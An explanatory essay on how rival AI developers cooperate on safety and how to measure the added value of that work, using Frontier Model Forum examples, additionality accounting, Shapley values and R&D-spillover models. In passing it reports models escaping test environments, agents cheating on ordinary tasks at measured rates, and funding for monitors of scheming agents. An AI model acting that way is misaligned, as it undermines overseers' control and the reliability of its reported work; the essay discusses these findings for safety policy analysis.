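# The added value of joint safety work among competing AI developers

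## How rival AI developers work together on safety

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete for customers, staff and chips. Since 2023, some of these rivals have also done part of their safety work together. They have tested one another's models, exchanged warnings about attacks, jointly funded outside research and written common guidelines. They are mostly concerned about large harms, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, or models that act outside their developers' control.

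Joint safety work is safety research, testing, information sharing, funding or standard-setting that two or more competing developers agree to do together. Developers clearly do such work, but it is much harder to tell whether it achieves more than the same companies would have achieved separately with the same people, computing power and time.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Much of the cooperation takes place through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on July 26, 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director named the same six members, which do not include xAI, to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

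The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates for the organisation: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum is a non-profit and does not lobby. Representatives of its member companies sit on its board, and most of them hold policy posts. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company's model can trail the leading ones and still qualify.

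To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, that it has a track record of safety, and that it means to contribute. The safety condition makes the Forum's effect harder to measure. Because the Forum admits only companies that already have a safety record, members would probably look safer than non-members even if membership changed nothing.

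Member fees pay for all this, and the sums are modest. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025. The full cost is higher because members also lend the Forum their own experts, whose salaries do not appear in its accounts.

### Five forms of joint work

In mutual model testing, rival developers check each other's models for dangerous behaviour that the models' own developers may have missed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Developers also share threat information, such as warnings about weaknesses and attackers that one company has encountered and another may face. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share this information.

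Companies can also pool money for outside researchers. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's four founders set up in October 2023 with four other funders, including the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* promised more than $10 million, mainly for new tests of dangerous capabilities and better red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do. The Meridian Institute ran the Fund at first, and the Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

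The Fund's first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second gave a little over $5.2 million to 11, which the Forum chose from more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for instance, received money for monitors that watch AI agents for scheming (secretly working against their instructions), and the California Institute of Technology for software that detects engineered protein threats. The Fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that the non-profit SecureBio uses to check whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The two rounds total about $9.2 million. The Forum reports allocating "more than $10m", and its annual report does not itemise the difference but mentions some direct funding to grantees.

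Common standards let developers measure or report the same thing in the same way. In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks (reproducible tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that could help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likened the scale to CVSS, the system security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum argues that companies without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and patch minor ones first. The Forum has yet to establish that different assessors using the scale reach similar ratings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic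 are also planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The most contested form of cooperation is an agreement to limit the pace of development, and the closest example is only alleged. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to "pace the frontier", four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to compete less. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that his company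 would not wait for one. The legal question was still open two months later, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such an agreement counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

### Why rivals help one another, and why they hold back

One AI company's accident can hurt all of them, so each has a stake in how careful its rivals are. On November 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, unveiled recommendations for stricter AI rules. They followed dozens of incidents in which, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If California adopts the recommendations, every AI company will have to meet state standards and undergo independent testing, and the state will be able to order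 an emergency shutdown. These rules would apply even to developers with spotless records.

Rivals may also share a flaw. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All four developers have the problem and would benefit from a solution. But the differences in their rates also show why a developer might keep a solution to itself. If OpenAI knows something about preventing cheating that Google does not, the gain from sharing it would be large, but nearly all of it would go to OpenAI's competitors.

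Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and its producer cannot easily keep anyone out. Published safety knowledge comes close to this. The Virology Capabilities Test does not wear out with use, and a developer can benefit from it without having paid into the AI Safety Fund.

Suppose a new safety test costs $3 million to build and would be worth $1 million to each of six companies. No company will build it alone, because it would lose $2 million. If all six split the bill, each pays $500,000 and comes out $500,000 ahead. But a company can do better by free riding, which means benefiting from other people's effort while cutting its own. If it drops out while the other five carry on, it pays nothing and gains the full $1 million. The other five pay $600,000 each and still profit, so they have no good reason to cancel the project. If every company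 reasons this way, nobody builds the test.

The case for a joint project depends on how much the test is worth to each company. If it were worth $4 million to one of the six, that company would build it alone, and a joint project would mostly divide the cost.

Companies can limit free riding by sharing safety results only within their group, but outsiders then can't use those results, and an accident at an outside company hurts the members too. Joint efforts often leave out some developers. In late 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", promising to develop common technical standards. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

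Secrecy is another obstacle, because a useful account of how a safeguard fails can also show a rival how the company built it. Lawyers worry about such exchanges too, even when nobody proposes slowing development. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information competitors may share under antitrust and export control law. But in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to cover his company's safety work with Anthropic and Google.

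Joint safety work also uses resources that frontier developers compete for: researchers who can do this kind of work, computing power, and time before a release. A researcher who spends a month on a rival's model loses a month of work on her own company's. The computing power used for a joint test could have trained a model, served paying customers or run a different safety test. Delaying a launch two weeks for a partner's results gives competitors two extra weeks. Even the jailbreak scale, which required no purchases, took the time of security experts across the member companies. The AI Safety Fund also took effort from people outside those companies. In its second round, roughly 90 teams wrote proposals that received no funding, and the winners waited about a year between the call for proposals and the announcement.

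Joint work can also save effort. If six companies share one virology test, they don't each have to build their own. But joint work saves effort overall only if coordinating takes less effort than the companies save by sharing, and nobody can assume that in advance.

### Activity and achievement

By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. In his testimony, Meserole also listed the information-sharing mechanism, the $10 million in research funding and new risk management practices. These are all outputs, whereas an outcome is a change in safety, such as a flaw that a company fixed or a harm that did not happen. An issue brief leads to an outcome only if someone at a company reads it, tests a model differently because of it, finds a problem that the old test would have missed, and fixes it. The list of briefs is good evidence that the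 companies cooperated, but little evidence that any of the later steps took place.

Even a real outcome might have happened without the joint work. The baseline is what the companies, and everyone they affect, would have done without it. People easily confuse this with the situation before the work began, but the two can differ greatly. Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its later Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. If Google had joined a joint project against cheating between those releases, a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of almost 55 percentage points to the project, although the models differ in other ways (Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line) and Google's engineers had their own reasons to work on the problem.

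It is hard to tell how much the AI Safety Fund added to what would have happened without it. Earlier in 2023, the Forum's founders had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and the Forum described the Fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. Without the Fund, the companies would still have been committed to it, and they might have given grants separately or done something cheaper. The philanthropists might have supported some of the same researchers on their own. The Forum's announcement gives one total for companies and philanthropists together, so it is hard to say how much the companies contributed, let alone how much of that they would not have spent otherwise.

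The White House Accord raises a similar problem. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this set of voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, judged in *AISN #83* that the commitments do not appear to go much further than what frontier developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would embed outside evaluators. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. For Anthropic and OpenAI, much of that outside scrutiny would probably have happened without the Accord. The Accord may have changed more at companies that had promised less, and the regular meetings on standards it provides for may prove more important than the commitments.

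The added value of joint work is the outcome with it minus the baseline outcome, for everyone affected, including companies that stayed out and people who have never used an AI model. Added value can be negative, because a project that draws good researchers away from more useful work can leave everyone less safe even if it produces a good report.

The opportunity cost of joint work is the safety gain that the same staff, computing power and time would have produced in their best other use. For the experts who wrote the jailbreak scale, that use might have been several weeks of repairing jailbreaks. It may differ from what they would actually have done, since their employers might have put them on product work instead. The scale could then improve on that baseline and still do less for safety than the repairs would have done.

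## How added value is defined and calculated

The definition of added value fits on one line:

added value = outcome with the joint work − outcome in the baseline

Added value is the difference between the outcome with the joint work and the outcome without it, measured at the same date and for the same people. A before-and-after comparison can understate added value as well as overstate it. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a British manual for judging regeneration projects, gives the example of an area with 8,000 jobs when a project starts and 20,000 ten years later. If employment would otherwise have fallen to 5,000, the project added 15,000 jobs, which is more than the observed rise of 12,000. Likewise, if attackers improve every month, a programme that only keeps the number of successful attacks flat may have achieved a lot.

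### Two labs with the same flaws

Suppose, in a made-up example, that two AI labs, A and B, build models that share many flaws. Working separately for a year, A finds and fixes 40 of the shared flaws and B finds and fixes 35. Both labs find 20 of the same flaws, so between them they find 55 different flaws and make 75 fixes, where a fix means one flaw repaired in one lab's model.

Now suppose they run a joint programme instead. Meetings, legal review and shared tools take people away from searching, so A finds only 36 flaws and B only 31. Because 17 flaws are on both lists, they find 50 different flaws in total. The labs share all their findings and each repairs all 50 flaws, so they make 100 fixes.

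The partners will probably instead report how many fixes they learned from each other. A repairs 14 flaws that only B had found, and B repairs 19 that only A had found, for a total of 33. The rest of the calculation will show that 33 is much too high as a measure of what the programme achieved, even though every repair is real and the partners can document it.

The programme also lowered the number of distinct flaws found from 55 to 50, so it would have done harm if the aim were to discover as many flaws as possible. The example counts fixes because a flaw that B knows about can still hurt people who use A's model. Counting fixes in this way treats all flaws as equally serious and leaves out those that neither lab finds, though an evaluator could estimate their number from the overlap between the two labs' lists.

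### Three possible baselines

The simplest baseline assumes that the labs would have had no contact. On that assumption, they would have made 75 fixes without the programme, so it added 25. But AI labs are rarely that isolated, because their researchers publish papers, meet at conferences and take what they know to new employers.

There were 35 fixes to pass along, 20 for flaws that only A had found and 15 for flaws that only B had found. Suppose publication and staff movement would have passed along 15 of them within the year without any programme. The baseline is then 90, and the programme added 10.

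*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, similarly includes in the baseline whatever people and organisations would do to reach their goals without the new policy. It calls this baseline "business as usual" and warns that it "does not mean doing nothing". Understating how well things would go without a policy exaggerates the policy's benefit, so a baseline that assumes no contact between developers exaggerates the added value of joint safety work.

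In a third baseline, an independent body tests both models and reports everything it finds to both labs. Suppose this would add 8 fixes to the 90, for a baseline of 98. Four of the 8 are made when one lab learns about flaws that the other already knew about. The other four come from two flaws that neither lab had found and that both labs then fix.

How much the programme adds to that depends on whether the labs keep the tester. If they drop the tester because they can now rely on each other, they make 100 fixes, so the programme adds 2. If they keep the tester, they also learn about the two flaws that neither lab had found, which brings the total to 104, so the programme adds 6.

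| Without the programme | Fixes in the baseline | Fixes with the programme | Added value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The labs have no contact | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| The labs publish, and staff change jobs | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| An outside tester also works, and the programme replaces it | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| An outside tester also works, and carries on beside the programme | 98 | 104 | 6 |

An evaluator can't choose whichever baseline she likes, because what would have happened without the programme is a question of fact, even though nobody can observe the answer. The answer can also change over time. If California makes independent testing compulsory, as its governor's recommendations propose, every company's baseline there will need to include it. A joint programme that added 10 before the law might then add only 6, even if it works just as well as before.

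If nobody would have hired the tester, the programme still added 10, and the tester matters only for the opportunity cost.

The measured added value also depends on when the evaluator counts. The Homes and Communities Agency treats an effect as additional if it comes earlier than it otherwise would have. Papers take months to appear, so an evaluator who counts before they come out will find an added value closer to 25 than to 10. To avoid this, the evaluator could count the months each flaw stayed open, since that is when someone could have exploited it.

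The figure of 15 fixes spread by publication is the least certain number in the example, and it would be the hardest to find in a real evaluation. The UK government asks its appraisers to calculate a "switching value" for assumptions like this, meaning the value at which the project stops being worthwhile. Here it is 25, so if publication and staff movement would have spread more than 25 of the 35 possible fixes, the labs would have done better without the programme. It may be easier to judge whether the true figure is above or below 25 than to estimate it exactly.

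### From the gross effect to the added value

Evaluators of public programmes would call the partners' 33 fixes a gross effect. British appraisal guidance lists the corrections that turn a gross effect into a net one. The Green Book defines deadweight, displacement, leakage and substitution. The government has withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency guide as no longer current, but the housing ministry, MHCLG, still uses deadweight, displacement and leakage in the technical annex to its appraisal guide, which it updated in February 2026.

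Deadweight is the part of the gross effect that would have happened anyway. In the example, it is the 15 fixes that would have spread through publication and staff movement.

Substitution happens when an organisation swaps one activity for a similar one to take part in a programme. For example, a firm might dismiss one worker and hire another because the new one comes with a subsidy. The two labs moved people from their own searches to joint work, so fixes from their own discoveries fell by 8, from 75 to 67.

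Subtracting both from the partners' figure gives 33 − 15 − 8 = 10, the same answer as 100 − 90. The partners' count was too high because it included every fix that moved between the labs and left out the fixes that the labs gave up to make this happen.

Displacement is a gain in one place that comes with a loss in another. Suppose the programme depended on researchers hired from a third lab, C, where they would otherwise have made 6 fixes. The added value would then fall from 10 to 4. Neither partner would notice, because the loss appears only in C's records. The Homes and Communities Agency warned of the same problem in regeneration projects that use up scarce skilled labour, and researchers who can find dangerous flaws in frontier models are also scarce.

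The displacement an evaluator finds depends heavily on the size of the area she examines. The Homes and Communities Agency reports that in City Challenge, a British urban regeneration programme, displacement cancelled 10% of the new housing within the target areas, 38% across the surrounding district, 84% across the county and 100% across the region. The programme had moved housing around the region without adding to it, and an evaluation that covered only the target areas would have missed almost all of this displacement. An evaluation of joint safety work that examines only the partners has the same weakness.

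Leakage is the share of the benefit that goes to people outside the group a programme is meant to help. If a programme is meant to protect customers of A and B, and lab C makes 5 fixes after reading the partners' published results, those fixes are leakage. But flaws in C's model can hurt the public as much as flaws in A's. The Homes and Communities Agency sets leakage at zero when a project has no particular target group, and it doubts that appraisers should ignore benefits to outsiders when the purpose is to correct a market failure. Added value as defined here covers everyone affected, so C's 5 fixes raise it from 4 to 9. The partners may not count those fixes as a benefit, since C is a competitor that contributed nothing, and they may decide to publish less.

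The Homes and Communities Agency combined the corrections in a formula:

net additional impact = [GI × (1 − L) × (1 − Dp) × (1 − S) × M] − [GI\* × (1 − L\*) × (1 − Dp\*) × (1 − S\*) × M\*]

GI is the gross impact, and L, Dp and S are the fractions lost to leakage, displacement and substitution. M is a multiplier for knock-on effects such as extra local spending. The asterisks mark the same quantities in the baseline, so the second bracket is deadweight.

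The formula adjusts the baseline as well as the programme's results. In one of the guide's examples, public money helps to turn an old mill site into 50 homes, and private developers would have built 20 there without it. Displacement is 30% in both cases, which leaves 35 homes with the money and 14 without, so the money added 21. If an appraiser adjusted only the 50, she would get 35 − 20 = 15 and understate the project's added value.

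Percentages are convenient when nobody has detailed records, but using them means assuming that each correction removes the same share of what the previous one left. The two labs can count individual fixes, so subtraction works better for them. They would still need to watch for effects outside the count, such as offsetting, where the labs develop faster because their models have become safer.

Deadweight of 15 out of 33 is about 45%, close to the average of about 40% for British economic development projects in research cited by the Homes and Communities Agency. Those projects had little in common with AI safety, so the comparison is only a reason not to assume that deadweight is small.

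Added value is also hard to estimate by asking people. When evaluators of City Challenge asked how much would have happened anyway, programme and project managers said 41% for housing, while the people who benefited said 10%. For business support, the beneficiaries gave the higher figure, 36% compared with the managers' 15%.

### When a group achieves more than its parts

Game theorists have a general way to describe what groups achieve by working together. They call any set of players who act together a coalition, and they write v(S) for what coalition S can achieve. A game is superadditive if merging never makes two coalitions worse off in total. In symbols, as in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024),

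v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

for any coalitions S and T that have no members in common. The two labs pass this test if v(A) is 40 and v(B) is 35, because together they make 100 fixes.

Theorists have often assumed that nearly all games are superadditive. *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* gives the usual argument, that a merged group can always carry on doing what its members did separately. It also gives the main objection, that forming a group has drawbacks of its own. If coordination had taken so much time that A found only 25 flaws and B only 22, with 12 on both lists, the labs would have had 35 different flaws to share. Each lab would have fixed all 35, for a total of 70 fixes, fewer than the 75 they made working separately.

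More fundamentally, v(A) may not be a single number. A fixes 40 flaws if it learns nothing from B, but up to 55 if B publishes everything it finds. So the figure of 40 for what A achieves "alone" is the no-contact baseline again, which assumes that A learns nothing from B.

Part of this problem has a standard solution. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, let the worth of a coalition depend on how all the other players have grouped themselves. Their partition function V(S, π) gives the worth of coalition S when the players are divided into groups according to the partition π. Suppose lab C makes 30 fixes when all three labs work separately and 24 when A and B join forces and hire some of its researchers. A partition function records both numbers, while the ordinary function v can record only one and so omits the displacement.

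This accuracy requires more numbers. With three labs, v needs 7 and V needs 10. With six, the current membership of the Frontier Model Forum, v needs 63 and V needs 674, more than anyone could measure. A partition function captures only who works with whom, so an analyst must make separate assumptions about other choices, such as how much each lab publishes.

Once coalitions affect outsiders, superadditivity no longer guarantees that full cooperation is best. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, showed that the natural extension of superadditivity to such games is too weak for this. An example with three identical labs shows why:

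| How the labs group themselves | Fixes by each group | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three separate | 40, 40, 40 | 120 |
| Two together, one outside | 84, 30 | 114 |
| All three together | 116 | 116 |

The fact that companies keep joining a safety programme, and are better off for joining, doesn't prove that the programme adds anything overall. For example, three labs might make 120 fixes when working separately. If two of them join forces, they make 84 fixes instead of 80, but they hire people away from the third lab, which drops from 40 to 30. The third lab then benefits from joining them, because the three together make 116 fixes, compared with 114 if it stays out. Each merger benefits the labs that take part in it, yet the three labs end up making 4 fewer fixes than they did at the start.

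Cooperation can also help outsiders, as when C reads what A and B have published. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) calls the effect of other players' merger on a coalition a positive externality if the coalition benefits and a negative externality if it is harmed. The paper deals only with games in which full cooperation beats every other partition. An evaluator of joint safety work would need to find out whether that condition holds.

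The same paper describes two simple assumptions about outsiders, either that they all work separately or that they all work together. In the three-lab table, one lab on its own would make 40 fixes if the other two worked separately, but 30 if they worked together. An evaluator who wants to know what one company gains from belonging to the Forum likewise has to decide whether the Forum would survive if that company left.

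### Dividing the credit

Measuring a gain does not determine how to divide the credit for it. In the two-lab example (without the hiring from C), the programme added 10 fixes. There would have been no programme if either lab had stayed out, so each lab's marginal contribution is 10. If both labs put this figure in their annual reports, readers who add the two will count 20 fixes, twice as many as the programme produced.

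The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. Imagine the partners joining one at a time, and note how much each adds at the moment it joins. Then average over every possible order. If A joins first, it adds nothing, because there is no programme with only one lab, and B then adds 10. If B joins first, the numbers are reversed. Each lab's average is 5. For n players, the formula for player i is

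φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S have joined before i.

Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions, which *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) sets out. The shares must add up to the whole. Players whose roles are interchangeable must get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of its shares in the two games. The proof assumes that everyone ends up in one group and that coalitions have no effect on outsiders. De Clippel and Serrano dropped the second assumption in *Marginal Contributions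 and Externalities in the Value* (2007) and arrived at a range of possible payoffs for each player around a value that leaves out effects on outsiders.

People who evaluate charities disagree about whether donors should use Shapley values or marginal contributions. Suppose two foundations can jointly pay for a project that saves 10 lives, or each can pay for a smaller project that saves 6. If each foundation assumes that the other will back the joint project, its marginal contribution to that project is 10 lives, more than the 6 it would save with a smaller project. Both then choose the joint project and save 10 lives instead of 12. If they had used Shapley values, they would have chosen the smaller projects, because each foundation's share of the joint project is only 5 lives.

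But suppose one foundation has already paid for its half and can't get the money back. The other must choose between completing the joint project, which saves 10 lives, and funding its own, which saves 6. It should complete the joint project, and it would choose correctly by using its marginal contribution of 10 but not its Shapley value of 5. Marginal contributions work when everyone else's decision is fixed. When the decisions are still open, the foundations would do best to compare the totals, 12 and 10, and choose together.

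The same goes for AI companies. A lab thinking of leaving a programme should ask what would be lost if it left, which in the example is all 10 extra fixes. Two labs deciding whether to start one should compare 100 fixes with 90. Neither decision requires dividing the credit between the labs.

In some cases, dividing the added value may be pointless. For a new railway that needs stations, track and signals, the UK government advises appraisers not to assign part of the benefits to the signals, because signals are useful only as part of a working railway. A joint test that needs one lab's model and another lab's expertise is similar.

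Shapley values split whatever total an evaluator enters, so they also can't show whether there was a gain to divide. If she uses the partners' count of 33, each lab gets credit for 16.5 fixes, and the shares add up even though 23 of those fixes were not a gain. If the programme had prevented more fixes than it produced and the true total were −4, each lab's share would be −2.

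## Economic models of rivals that share research or security information

The calculation for labs A and B held each lab's staff and money fixed. Real companies set their own budgets, and a company that expects to receive a rival's results may do less work itself, or more. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s, first for rivals that share industrial research and later for companies that warn one another about computer attacks.

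### Research that leaks to a rival

Much of this work builds on *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In its model, two firms make the same product, and each decides how much research to do to cut its production cost. A share β of each firm's results, called the spillover, also reaches the rival for free. β ranges from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does. Each firm then decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output Q rises, so that price = a − bQ.

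Firm i's cost of making one unit is

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

where A is the cost before any research, xᵢ is the cut from the firm's own research and xⱼ is the cut that the rival's research gives the rival. A cut of xᵢ costs γxᵢ²/2 in research spending, so a cut twice as large costs four times as much.

Economists solve a model like this backwards, starting with production. Once both firms have done their research, firm i produces

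qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The main result comes from the term with xⱼ. A firm's output rises by 2/(3b) when its own cost falls by $1, and falls by 1/(3b) when its rival's cost falls by $1, because the rival takes some of its sales. If the rival's research lowers the rival's cost by $1, it also lowers the firm's cost by β dollars, so the net effect on the firm's output is proportional to 2β − 1. The firm therefore gains from its rival's research when more than half of the results leak and loses when less than half do.

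A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores what its research does to the rival's profit. Two firms that set their budgets together, to maximise their combined profit, take that effect into account. They therefore do more research than they would separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below. The cut from each firm's own research is

separate budgets: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

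joint budgets: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Suppose that A is $100, a is $200, b is 1 and γ is 2. The formulas then give these results:

| | β = 0.8, separate | β = 0.8, joint | β = 0.2, separate | β = 0.2, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost cut from each firm's own research | $17.5 | $31.3 | $26.3 | $15.9 |
| Cost per unit after all research | $68.4 | $43.8 | $68.4 | $81.0 |
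| Total output | 87.7 | 104.2 | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| Price | $112.3 | $95.8 | $112.3 | $120.6 |
| Profit per firm | $1,616 | $1,736 | $1,231 | $1,323 |

When the spillover is 0.8, joint budgets nearly double the research and customers pay less, but when it is 0.2, they cut research by 40% and customers pay more. The firms would want to cooperate in both cases because their profits rise. In the low-spillover case, they gain $183 between them, while their customers lose $698.

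In this model, the firms still compete when they sell. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also solved a version in which the firms agree on output. With a spillover of 0.8, this raises each firm's cost cut further, to $37.8, but output drops to 84.0, less than with no cooperation at all. *Collusion through joint R&D* found evidence of this danger in American data, where large networks of research ventures between direct competitors made collusion in the product market more likely.

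### Pooling results and setting budgets together

In the 1988 model, setting research budgets jointly does not change the spillover, so the partners learn no more from each other than before. Most real joint programmes exist to share information. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) therefore treats pooling results and coordinating budgets as separate choices. In its model, firms that pool results but set their own budgets make less technical progress and charge higher prices than firms that work independently. The combined benefit to customers and producers is greatest when firms pool results and also set budgets jointly. This holds whenever the firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

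The 1988 formulas can illustrate why. Suppose that 20% of results leak when the firms keep to themselves and 100% when they pool.

| | Cut from each firm's own research | Total cut in cost per unit | Price | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cooperation | $26.3 | $31.6 | $112.3 | $1,231 |
| Joint budgets only | $15.9 | $19.0 | $120.6 | $1,323 |
| Pooled results only | $14.3 | $28.6 | $114.3 | $1,633 |
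| Both | $40.0 | $80.0 | $80.0 | $2,000 |

If firms only pool their results, each knows that its research will help its rival as much as itself, so it does about half as much. Each firm receives all of its rival's results, but both have cut back, so their costs end up higher than with no cooperation. If firms only set their research budgets jointly, few results reach the partner and research mostly takes sales from it, so the firms agree to do less. If they do both, every result lowers both firms' costs, and the firms count both savings when they set the budget.

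The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement looks most like pooling information without coordinating spending, since each member still sets its own safety budget. The AI Safety Fund comes closer to doing both, because its funders jointly pay for research that others can use, though on a small scale.

The $80 cut in the last row is probably too large. The two firms spend $3,200 in total to achieve it, while one laboratory spending the same amount would achieve a cut of only about $57. Two laboratories do better in the model because research gets steeply more expensive within each one and because they never discover the same thing, whereas Labs A and B had 20 flaws in common. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) questioned the 1988 model for large spillovers because of these increasing returns across firms. It also found that the models of d'Aspremont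 and Jacquemin and of Kamien and colleagues conflict on some key conclusions and policy advice. The reasons why budgets rise or fall are more useful for AI than the sizes of the changes.

Later models complicate the case for bringing everyone into one programme. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) showed that several competing ventures can do better than a single one. *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers* found that a firm prefers separate research to a full joint venture when it leaks little and its rival leaks a lot. An AI company that publishes little but reads everything its rivals publish may have the same preference.

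Companies can also do joint and private research at the same time, as AI companies do. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models such firms and finds that each kind of research makes the other more productive. In its model, when two firms compete on quantity, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share grows with the spillover.

### Spending less on security

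Companies that share security information want to avoid losses, and the information may be no more than a warning. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on computer security. Each tries to keep this total as low as possible:

(chance of a breach × loss from a breach) + security spending

A firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more on security and as its partner spends and shares more. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and each shares a quarter of what it learns. Each then spends $8 million, receives $2 million worth of protection from the other, and is as safe as before. The 20% saving comes entirely from avoiding duplicated work.

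A firm spends less on security whenever its partner's information makes its own next dollar of spending less useful. Whether the firm ends up safer depends on how its own spending and the shared information combine. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach is 1/[(x + 1)(y + 1)], where x is the firm's own spending and y is the spending its partner shares, both in millions of dollars. If a breach would cost $100 million and each firm shares three quarters of its information, each cuts its spending from $9 million to $4 million, and the chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. In another example, a firm cuts its spending by only 8%, but its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm accepts the extra risk because it saves more on security than it expects to lose from the higher chance of a breach.

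So the size of a budget cut does not show whether security has improved or worsened. In the accounts of any joint programme, lower spending might mean that the partners have stopped repeating each other's work, or that each is free riding on the other.

A drop in spending can also be part sensible saving and part free riding. In the example where each firm cut its spending from $9 million to $4 million, a manager in charge of both budgets would spend about $5.3 million at each firm, because she would count the protection that each firm's spending gives the other. The chance of a breach would then be 3.2%. So of the $5 million that each firm cut, about $3.7 million was a sensible saving and $1.3 million was free riding. The accounts would show only the total cut, and nobody could tell from the fall in breaches that the firms could have done better. Economists have faced a similar puzzle over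 research spending at SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers.

All of this assumes that someone enforces the sharing. In Gordon and colleagues' model, when each firm can choose how much to share, both share nothing. If one firm shares more, its partner needs to spend less on security and so has less to share in return, which leaves the first firm worse off. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an industry information-sharing centre after a security incident. That fits the prediction, although firms may also have stayed silent for fear of bad publicity.

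They suggest charging each member for the losses its partners suffer, minus the losses those partners would expect if everyone shared and spent the ideal amount. Each firm would then have the same interest as the group. But whoever set the charge would need to verify every loss and know how much each firm's spending reduces its risk. AI companies would find this hard to arrange, since they can't yet estimate with much confidence how much their own spending reduces their risk.

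### Spending more on security

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, got nearly the opposite result. In their main model, two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. When one firm shares or invests more, its rival responds by doing more of both.

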